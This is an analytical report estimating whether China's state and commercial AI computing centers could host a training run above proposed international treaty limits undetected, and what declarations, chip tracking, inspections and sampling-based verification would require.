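China's state computing capacity could host a training run above the stricter limits researchers have proposed. There is no public evidence that it has hosted one in secret. Reaching the highest proposed limit would take one of China's largest known sites more than a year. A state could most easily break an agreement at a center that outsiders already know about, because satellite images can show that a data center is running but not what its chips are working on.

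### What 10,000 H100s can do in 90 days

An H100's rated speed is 989 × 10^12 operations per second at FP16. Suppose that 10,000 of them reach 35% of that speed, a little below the 40% to 50% that CAICT considers a good result, and run for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. They would perform:

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 operations

That is 21.6 million chip-hours, nearly eight times what DeepSeek reported for its V3 model.

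Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that four set a numerical limit on training. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations, and Al Ramiah and colleagues set the limit at 10^25. Proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues both set the ban at 10^27 but would require a license from 10^25. The example run would exceed the first two limits and need a license under the other two proposals.

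The table shows how many H100-equivalents it takes to reach a given total at 35% of rated speed.

| Total operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Chips needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 370 | 90 |
| 10^25 | 3,700 | 920 |
| 10^26 | 37,000 | 9,200 |
| 10^27 | 370,000 | 92,000 |

Whether state computing capacity could host an undeclared training run therefore depends mostly on the limit. Wuhan's AI computing center, which is small by current standards, could pass 10^24 operations in about 83 days. To pass a limit of 10^27, the developer would need a larger site than any that outsiders have measured in China, or a very long time.

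Some of the proposals also limit a cluster's speed, whatever it is used for. Miotti and colleagues set the ceiling at 10^19 operations per second, which is about 10,100 H100s at FP16, so the cluster in the example would only just be legal. Aguirre's ceiling is ten times higher. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters with as few as 16 H100s.

A run of 2.7 × 10^25 operations would be small next to the largest known ones. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 19 times as many. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests about 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that outsider's guess is right, the example run is about a fiftieth of the size.

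A smaller run could still matter. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that agreements would have to lower their limits over time, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

### Fifty-two facilities with more than 10,000 chips

The official count of 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, which Xinhua repeated in November, doesn't include their owners, locations or chip types. Some of the 52 surely belong to state carriers and some to private cloud companies, but outsiders can't determine how many belong to each group.

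The type of chip makes a large difference. The table uses ChinaTalk's conversions and assumes that every chip reaches 35% of its rated speed.

| 10,000 chips of this type | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days (× 10^25) | Days to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 10,000 | 2.7 | 33 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 7,700 | 2.1 | 44 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 3,400 | 0.9 | 99 |
| Hygon (average) | 1,700 | 0.4 | 201 |
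| Nvidia H20 | 1,500 | 0.4 | 224 |

With any of these chips, a facility of this size could pass 10^24 operations within a little over three weeks. Passing 10^25 would take between five weeks and seven and a half months, depending on the chip. These times are based on minimum capacity, since all 52 facilities have more than 10,000 chips and some have many times that number.

The 35% assumption is probably generous to the Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and badly documented. It concludes that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them, but can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats whether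 that is technically plausible as a question worth investigating. A government willing to break an agreement would presumably put up with some wasted chip time anyway.

A facility with 10,000 chips also may not be a single cluster. Its owner may have divided the chips among many customers, or installed them in buildings without a fast connection. Still, a cluster of this size is no longer difficult to build. Jiemian's *From chips to systems* (2026) quotes an industry representative as saying that China can broadly manage clusters of around 10,000 cards, but that keeping a network stable becomes far harder as clusters approach 100,000.

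Huawei's whole site at Horinger, near Hohhot, would have to run for about 413 days to reach the highest proposed limit, 10^27 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which would perform about 2.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Colossus 2, the largest American site, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and could reach the limit in a month.

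### The 100,000-card cluster in Zhengzhou

The clearest example of larger-scale state computing capacity is the Sugon 8000, also called the Dawning 8000, at the main site of the National Supercomputing Internet in Zhengzhou. The cluster was already in use when China exhibited it at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

The Zhengzhou site began trial operation in February with more than 30,000 Chinese accelerators and had 60,000 by April, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Its maker, Sugon, announced on 10 July that the full system was in service, according to *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成* (毛 and 梁, 2026). *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (China Daily, 2026) describes a wall of black server racks in the exhibition hall at the Shanghai conference later that month. The hardware was on display again in October at a national conference on high-performance computing,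 *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports.

Sugon's published descriptions of the cluster emphasize the number of cards and their support for precisions from FP64 down to 8 bits, so outsiders have to guess its total speed. *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (陈, 2026) names Hygon as one source of the chips. If all the cards matched the average Hygon chip in ChinaTalk's count, the cluster would equal about 16,600 H100s and could perform 4.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If they were as fast as Huawei's 910C, it would equal 77,000 H100s and could perform 2.1 × 10^26 operations in the same period. Both totals are well above the two lower limits and well below 10^27.

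Those totals apply only if the whole machine can work on one model. 陈 reports that more than 70 applications have run on 10,000 cards at once, a tenth of the cluster. The examples are scientific simulations. Li Bin, a Sugon executive, said that going from 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators takes far more than adding devices, because more parts mean more failures and any bottleneck can slow the entire system.

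The cluster also reached full use in its first week, with an average of 150,000 jobs a day, according to Alwihda Info's *China Activates Its First Fully Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster* (2026), which reprints a People's Daily article. If all 100,000 cards were working around the clock, the average job took 16 card-hours, so most jobs must have been small. Half the machine could still have trained a single large model while the other half ran the same number of jobs at an average of 8 card-hours each. But the cluster's many outside users would notice if a large part of it became unavailable for three months, though they might not learn why.

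Sugon and a Beijing research institute have already started work on a second cluster of the same size.

### Unreported work at a known center

In the simplest violation, the state declares a center and its chips correctly but doesn't report one of the jobs that run there. The chips, power supply, internal network and technicians are already in place, so the developer would need to bring only its researchers and data.

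Finding enough idle chips could be the main difficulty. The example run needs less than 1% of the card-hours that went unused in Chinese AI centers in 2025, by CAICT's count, but the advanced clusters have customers waiting. The government would probably have to displace some customers, which it could do more easily at a state carrier than at a private cloud company.

Satellite images would be of little use in detecting an undeclared training run, because a data center training a secret model looks the same from above as one answering chatbot requests. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also doubt that inspectors could reliably tell training from other work using outside measurements, such as power consumption, if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead them.

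An alternative is compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the entries, and the center shows that the declared work leaves too few chip-hours for a violation. One way to check an entry is to repeat part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust.

A lower limit on training runs is easier to violate, and inspectors must check more of the register to prove compliance. A center with 20,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 8 million chip-hours at 35% of rated speed, so inspectors would have to account for more than 81% of the center's time to rule one out. With a limit of 10^24, they would have to account for more than 98%. With a limit of 10^27, they wouldn't need the register at all, because the center couldn't do that much work in 90 days.

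Growth in inference will give inspectors more to check, because many of the chips that do inference could also train a model. In a forecast Xinhua reported in November, Liu Wenqiang expects inference to take up 85% of nearly 10,000 EFLOPS in 2030. The remaining 15% would still be about 1,500 EFLOPS, equal to 1.5 million H100s.

Detection also depends on who is hiding the run and from whom. If a company trained a model without telling Beijing, Chinese officials would have a fair chance of noticing, at least in a city like Xiamen, where centers send hourly readings for each customer's chips. If Beijing ordered the run, the same records would exist, but foreign inspectors would depend on the Chinese government to hand them over.

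The people involved could also reveal an undeclared run. A large run involves researchers, cluster engineers and whoever assigns the chips, and some of them would know that it should have been declared. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective and have good precedents in other agreements. Both would probably work less well against a government that had ordered the violation and could punish anyone who reported it.

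### A site missing from the declaration

A state could instead leave an entire data center off its list. It would then need chips missing from its declared inventory, as well as a building, a power connection and staff.

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so following them from the factory is more reliable than searching a whole country. The argument is strongest for chips that a state hasn't bought yet. China already has a large stock, including smuggled chips and others that outsiders can't trace to an owner. It also makes its own chips, and foreign sales records don't cover Huawei's deliveries, so inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as data centers.

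Building a new site takes long enough for outsiders to notice. Epoch AI used satellite images to follow construction at Horinger, starting with land clearing in October 2023. It inferred that the first building was operating 20 months later because the structure was finished and the cooling fans appeared to be turning. The images also show that only two of the campus's three zones have the heavy cooling that AI chips need.

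But Epoch also needed documents, such as a local announcement about one building's completion and a published occupancy rate for the district. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) concluded from Huawei's documentation that much of the campus is for AI. Fewer such documents would exist for a site that the state left out of its declaration.

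### How small a site can outsiders find?

The most direct evidence on satellite detection comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to identify data centers in images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four smaller ones. They equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and conclude that detection gets much harder below that size.

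A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel.

The 10-megawatt boundary is approximate. The classifier missed four facilities, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

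Chinese chips would also make a site easier to detect. Horinger has 170 megawatts of computing equipment providing 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei hardware would need 21 megawatts, twice the level at which the classifier succeeded every time. A site with smuggled Nvidia chips could do the same work with less power and cooling.

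Detecting a data center doesn't establish that it contains AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centers in China, run by over 60 operators, with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. If all the AI chips in the official total for September used as much power as Huawei's do at Horinger, they would need about 5.5 gigawatts, so more than three quarters of the mapped capacity must serve other purposes. The 52 facilities with more than 10,000 chips would be about one in twenty of the data centers on the map. An inspector would face a long list of ordinary data centers, any of which an operator could have refitted for AI.

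Far fewer sites have been studied as closely as Horinger. By September 2026, Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing at 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% of the world's AI chips is out of date. It dates from the catalog's launch, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 large sites, all in the United States.

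That improvement has hardly reached China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. The catalog is therefore missing at least 49 of the 52 facilities in the official count. Epoch AI (2026) also warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder for its researchers to find. A 100-megawatt site with Huawei chips would have about 48,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The classifier's success above 10 megawatts shows what is possible with good images of the right place, but the catalog better reflects what the public currently knows.

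Other ways of finding a site depend more on the cooperation of the state under inspection. Satellites can observe a site without that state's permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace. Electricity records have to come from the utility, and in China the state owns the main grid companies.

All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Concealment would lower the odds of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain.

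### One run spread over several centers

A developer could also divide a run among several centers. Two centers with 5,000 H100s each would match the example, except for the time lost exchanging results.

This arrangement makes sense mainly if an agreement exempts small centers. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large runs would push violators toward distributed training, and say that several centers of 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. That would greatly increase the inspectors' work in China, which has hundreds of AI computing centers, many with fewer than 1,000 chips.

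If a training run were split across several centers, each would be harder to identify from above than a single large site, but more people would be involved. Every center would need its own operators, and the company supplying the link between them, probably a state carrier, would see heavy traffic for months. A developer using spare capacity in different cities might also have to combine different chips.

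Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical safeguard in which inspectors limit how much data each small group of chips, for example 128, can exchange with the outside. The chips could still send and receive the text of users' requests, but not the much larger amounts of data that training needs. This would work against a run inside one building as well as one spread over several. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to anyone's code.

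China currently gains little from spreading a run over several centers at the limits of 10^24 and 10^25, because one large facility has enough chips. Spreading becomes more useful at 10^27, which would take more than four and a half sites the size of Horinger to reach in 90 days. The owners of those sites would have to stop most other work there. A run that large would be hard to hide from Chinese cloud customers, and even harder to hide from foreign governments.

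### Is there evidence of such a run?

There is no public evidence that China has carried out a large training run in secret, at a state center or anywhere else. No agreement currently limits training, so a Chinese developer that doesn't disclose a run isn't violating one.

AI developers commonly publish little about their training runs. Epoch AI found that several had published too little information for a direct estimate of the computing used to train their models, and outsiders have to guess at the largest American runs too. An unpublished run is therefore weak evidence of an intent to deceive.

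The capacity to host a run isn't evidence of intent either. China's large clusters have obvious commercial and scientific uses, and Chinese companies were short of advanced computing in 2026. The government has also publicized its biggest machine, at Zhengzhou. If spare capacity were grounds for suspicion, there would be more reason to suspect the United States, whose largest site has almost 14 times the computing power of Horinger.

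The lack of evidence of an undeclared training run isn't very reassuring. Epoch's catalog had only three Chinese sites in September 2026, and its images and permits wouldn't reveal one at any of them.

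## What would a declaration need that China does not publish?

A declaration would need a list of sites and chips. China publishes no such list for the whole country, only national totals and a few counts of large facilities. Government agencies probably already have the addresses and owners of most large sites and the chip models at many of them, so China could compile part of a declaration from existing records. There is little public evidence that any agency keeps a national record of serial numbers, chip transfers or training runs.

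China could also declare information without publishing it. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and diagrams of their weapons sites through a classified agreement. A list of computing sites could be confidential in the same way.

### What a register would contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed requirements. Its draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, would require each state to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would give the cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network links between them. States would have 120 days to submit it and would then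 update it at least every 90 days.

States would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips within the country or across a border. A broken chip would stay on the register until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction.

A state would have to file a separate report before starting any training run above 10^22 operations, about a week on 16 H100s. The report would include the training code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run.

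The draft also defines an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOPS at FP16, which would remove the ambiguity about numerical precision that makes MIIT's total hard to interpret.

Other proposals would require less. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking chip production, and five require reports on how computing is used. Only two would require computing providers to check their customers' identities.

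### Item by item

The table compares these requests with what China publishes. "Probably held" means there is evidence that some part of the Chinese government collects the information, though perhaps not for every site.

| Item | What proposals ask for | What China publishes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site addresses | Location of every cluster above a size limit | Regional totals, and project lists from a few places such as Shanghai | Probably held by the state but unpublished |
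| Owners | Not a separate field in the draft treaty's register | Names in some local lists and tenders | Probably held by the state but unpublished |
| Computing power | Speed of each cluster at a fixed precision | A national total at FP16 | Published only in aggregate |
| Chip counts | Number of chips in each cluster | Number of facilities with more than 10,000 | Published only in aggregate |
| Chip models | Type of every chip | Announcements about individual sites | Probably held by the state but unpublished |
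| Serial numbers and network links | Both, for every registered cluster | Nothing | Unknown |
| Imports | Notice of each shipment | Customs totals for servers | Published only in aggregate |
| Transfers inside China | Notice of each move | Nothing | Unknown |
| Users | Identity checks on customers, in two of eight proposals | Number of users on the state marketplace, and some voucher recipients | Probably held for some sites but unpublished |
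| Use of chips | A record of chip-hours | National rack occupancy | Published only in aggregate, for racks |
| Training runs | Code, data and total operations | Names of AI services approved for the public | Unknown |

China doesn't publish any of these items site by site for the whole country. The best evidence that officials hold more data than they publish is MIIT's requirement that operators register every site with more than 100 standard racks. At the city level, Xiamen's system collects chip models and customers' names. Global Times reports that more than 160 computing facilities had earned a green rating of 4A or above by the end of 2025. Assessors would almost certainly need data on a facility's equipment and electricity use to rate it.

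MIIT's register would still not meet the draft treaty's requirements. Its threshold is about 170 H100s, about ten times the treaty's limit of 16. A cluster just below MIIT's threshold could pass 10^24 operations in about 200 days at 35% of its rated speed, so China would also need reports from many smaller sites.

A complete declaration should also exceed MIIT's official total, because it would include chips in storage, broken chips awaiting destruction and presumably chips in Hong Kong. If China's declaration matched that total, inspectors would have reason to ask where those other chips were.

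Chinese regulators review AI models, but their approval comes too late to reveal a secret training run. By March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had approved 505 generative AI services, according to Strider and SCSP. A company needs this approval before it offers a model to the public, and by then it has finished most of the training. Strider and SCSP think the public lists probably omit many services with only military or intelligence uses.

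### What counts as a military tie?

MIIT's announcements give no separate figure for military and security users and do not make clear whether the total includes computers at military sites. In the main outside study of these users, Strider and SCSP reported that 88 of 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers had ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under American sanctions.

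The 856 organizations are a broader group than that description suggests. Strider and SCSP began with 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers of the 207 centers they had found. These were 228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes. They then added the companies' direct parents, which make up most of the 856 and may have no role in running a data center.

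An organization has a "tie" if it meets at least one of three tests:

- It has a link to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), for example as a registered supplier, or the US government has named it a "Chinese military company" (59 organizations).
- It has a link to the defense industry, such as buying from or selling to a state arms conglomerate (53).
- It owns, belongs to, supplies or buys from an organization on an American restricted list (29).

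The three numbers add up to 141, so many of the 88 met more than one test. Some of these ties could be ordinary trade. A company that buys equipment from a sanctioned supplier would count, even if all its own customers were hospitals and banks.

The share with ties, about 10%, isn't unusual for China's AI industry either. Strider and SCSP screened more than 2,000 companies that had registered AI services or algorithms with the internet regulator and found ties for 208, also about 10%. They provide their sources only on request, so readers can't easily check individual cases.

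Two of Strider and SCSP's case studies show how much computing centers' ties to the PLA can vary. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which two state-owned companies set up with Huawei, advertises services for the PLA, including drone development and military databases. This is fairly direct evidence that the center wants military work, but not that it has any. An undersea center off Hainan counts Sinnet, a registered PLA supplier, among its partners, but the use described in the case study is running AI assistants based on DeepSeek's models.

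Even a few military customers could complicate a declaration. The draft treaty's register covers clusters by size, regardless of who uses them. China could object that inspectors at a center like Chengdu's would see military secrets, even if most of its work is civilian.

### Smuggled chips and chips abroad

Serial numbers would be especially sensitive for smuggled chips. Nvidia and the server makers could match the numbers to their sales records and identify the intermediary that diverted each shipment. American prosecutors would want the same information, so China might omit the serial numbers, or leave the chips out of the declaration, to protect its suppliers. Negotiators might have to promise that nobody would use the register for export-control cases.

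Leaving these chips out would create a large gap, since ChinaTalk's median estimate is that they supply about a quarter of the AI computing power inside China. The treaty's phrase "where available" would also let a state register chips without their serial numbers.

Training runs on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad could go unreported. Under the draft, Malaysia would register the clusters on its territory. Each state would report training runs by organizations within its jurisdiction, so both Malaysia and China might be responsible for reporting a Chinese company's run in Malaysia. Unless the treaty assigned the duty to one of them, each could leave it to the other.

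China has a legal basis for asking its companies about their work abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that international law lets a state claim authority over its own companies' conduct in other countries. Both China and the United States already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

Finding those chips from public information would be difficult. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data-center projects outside the United States and could not identify an operator for 53%. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which probably understates their role because information about them is scarce. Most projects, in any country, had no public chip count, so this secrecy is common across the industry.

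### China's withdrawal from the Top500, and its return

China stopped submitting its fastest supercomputers to the Top500 around 2021, after American sanctions on the supercomputing center in Wuxi and the manufacturer Sugon, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. The Express Tribune (2026) says it stopped in 2023. Outsiders learned of two unlisted machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, from scientific papers. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the list, said Chinese researchers had told him they weren't allowed to submit.

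China's withdrawal from the TOP500 list ended, at least in part, in June 2026, when a machine in Shenzhen called LineShine entered in first place with a speed of 2.198 EFLOPS at FP64. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its location, builder, processor model, number of cores, network and power use of 42.2 megawatts, but the processor's designer and manufacturer are still unconfirmed. MIIT has published no comparable description of the 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators.

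Few other large Chinese machines have followed. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports 18 Chinese and 163 American systems on the November list. TOP500 (2026) notes that China reported no other big system, so the 100,000-card cluster in Zhengzhou is evidently missing. But ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) describes a new entry from China Telecom with Hygon processors and MetaX C588 accelerators, so a state carrier can evidently publish its chip models when it wants to.

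China's years of withdrawal from the list probably hid little AI computing, because Chinese and American cloud companies rarely submit their systems. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told reporters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the largest American cloud companies submitted theirs.

Counting only AI accelerators does have a weakness, since it would miss LineShine, which has none. Officials would presumably count LineShine as supercomputing power and leave it out of the intelligent total. Yet it reached 7.92 EFLOPS on a test that uses lower-precision arithmetic, equal to the rated speed of about 8,000 H100s. If developers could train a model at a third of that speed, they would pass 10^25 operations in about 44 days.

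It would train a model inefficiently, since 8,000 H100s need only about 12 megawatts. But a state that wanted to break an agreement might accept the electricity bill. The draft treaty would cover such a machine because its definition of AI chips can include other hardware that developers could repurpose for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors out of their analysis.

### What the United States publishes

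The United States doesn't publish a national total for AI computing. The Star explains that private companies own most of the equipment and measure it in different ways. It cites estimates that the country has between 50% and 75% of the world's AI computing capacity.

Outsiders estimate American capacity from company filings, building permits and satellite images, which have revealed far fewer sites in China. The public therefore knows more about where American AI computing is, although it has a better official figure for China's total.

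Neither government now publishes enough to fill in the draft treaty's register. American filings report spending and sometimes capacity, but rarely the number of chips at a site, and almost never their serial numbers or workloads. The United States would probably need a law to make private companies report. Scher and colleagues cite the law Congress passed in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies.

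### Does state direction help or hinder?

People who think state direction would help with a declaration can point out that the Chinese state already registers data centers, collects live data from many of them and owns the three main carriers. Under the draft treaty, governments are expected to find domestic chips by requiring companies to report them, searching distributors' sales records and questioning data-center technicians. China could start on all three quickly.

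In July 2026 the NDA's monitoring platform still covered only 59% of capacity. Companies and local governments also don't always do what Beijing asks. A 2023 directive demanded "rigid implementation" of the plan for the hubs, which Strider and SCSP take as a sign that builders had not been following it.

The main objection is that the Chinese government controls the records. If it ordered a secret training run, it could also order officials to alter the register. Scher and colleagues concede that a register gives less assurance when a state is willing to undermine its own search for chips.

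There is no public evidence that MIIT has falsified its total, which roughly matches outside counts. But that comparison is far too coarse to reveal a single missing cluster.

Another objection is that local officials benefit from reporting high figures, since their superiors judge them partly on racks and PFLOPS. This incentive leads them to exaggerate, whereas a state breaking an agreement would want to hide chips. The national total for 2025 is not obviously inflated, since it was slightly below ChinaTalk's count.

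Exaggerated statistics could still help a violator hide chips. If inspectors found fewer chips at declared sites than the official statistics implied, officials could say that a province had inflated its old figures. Inspectors would struggle to tell whether this was true or whether the chips were somewhere else. A physical count of chips is therefore a better starting point than the published total.

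The ties that Strider and SCSP found through shared suppliers are real, but such sharing isn't unique to China. American cloud companies also sell to the military, and El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the Top500, belongs to a nuclear-weapons laboratory. Both governments would want inspection methods that protect secrets.

On this evidence, state direction would help China compile a declaration more than it would help other countries trust one. A government that can demand reports from every operator can produce a register quickly, but inspectors would still need evidence from outside its control.

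### Production and sales records

Records of chip production and sales are useful because companies keep them for their own reasons, and some of those companies are outside China. By ChinaTalk's count, legal imports make up about a quarter of the AI computing power inside the country, and Nvidia and AMD have records of those sales. Smuggled chips make up another quarter, and for these, foreign companies know the first buyer but often not the last.

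The remaining half comes from Chinese-made chips, and most of the records for those are in China. But foreign companies make some essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten name TSMC for advanced chips and packaging, ASML for the most advanced chipmaking machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory. Where Chinese manufacturers used imported memory, the suppliers' records would give an upper limit on how many chips they could have made. That limit will become less useful as China produces more of its own memory.

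The draft treaty would therefore send monitors to the factories. They would follow each chip from the production of its memory and processor through packaging, sale and installation. A plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This would prevent new chips from disappearing, but it wouldn't locate the ones China already has. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement at home.

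### Counting chips on site

Inspectors could start counting chips without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of verification methods, likewise rates inspections as ready to use now, but warns that they take a lot of labor and don't provide continuous monitoring.

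Sampling would reduce the labor. A center with 10,000 chips might have 1,250 servers of eight chips each. If 5% of the servers were missing or didn't match the register, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This check would not detect a site that China had left off the list.

Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, which let a state request a visit to a site when it suspects another state of a violation. In the draft treaty, an Executive Council approves these visits. The council initially consists of the United States and China and generally decides by consensus. If that rule let each country veto an inspection on its own territory, the visits would be of little use.

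A refusal could itself count as a sign of a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement could treat a lack of cooperation this way, as happens with nuclear weapons.

### Rerunning samples of declared work

A count of chips can't show what the chips were used for. Three of the eight proposals would check their use by rerunning samples of a center's declared work on computers that both sides trust.

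A small sample can be enough to catch a large violation. A center with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^25 operations would use about 8 million of them, or 37%. To hide the run, the center would have to falsify the entries for those hours. If inspectors picked ten chip-hours at random, and rerunning always exposed a false entry, they would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one. If the limit were 10^24 operations, a run of that size would require falsifying only 3.7% of the hours, and inspectors would need about 80 samples for a 95% chance.

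But rerunning won't always expose a false entry. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, including code and data that a developer designs to pass the check, and AI models that give slightly different results each time they run. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order." The trusted computers would also need the same kinds of chips as the center. For many Chinese sites that means Huawei hardware, which American experts would have to examine before relying on it.

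Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six kinds of evidence. Three come from hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Without much more development, the hardware methods could probably be evaded by a determined state.

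Idle chips would be a particular difficulty in China because, by CAICT's count, customers left 63% of the card-hours at Chinese AI centers unused in 2025. Inspectors can't rerun an hour in which a chip did nothing, so they would need other proof that it was idle. Power meters could provide that proof once they are reliable enough. Until then, the surest method would be to switch the spare chips off and keep monitoring them.
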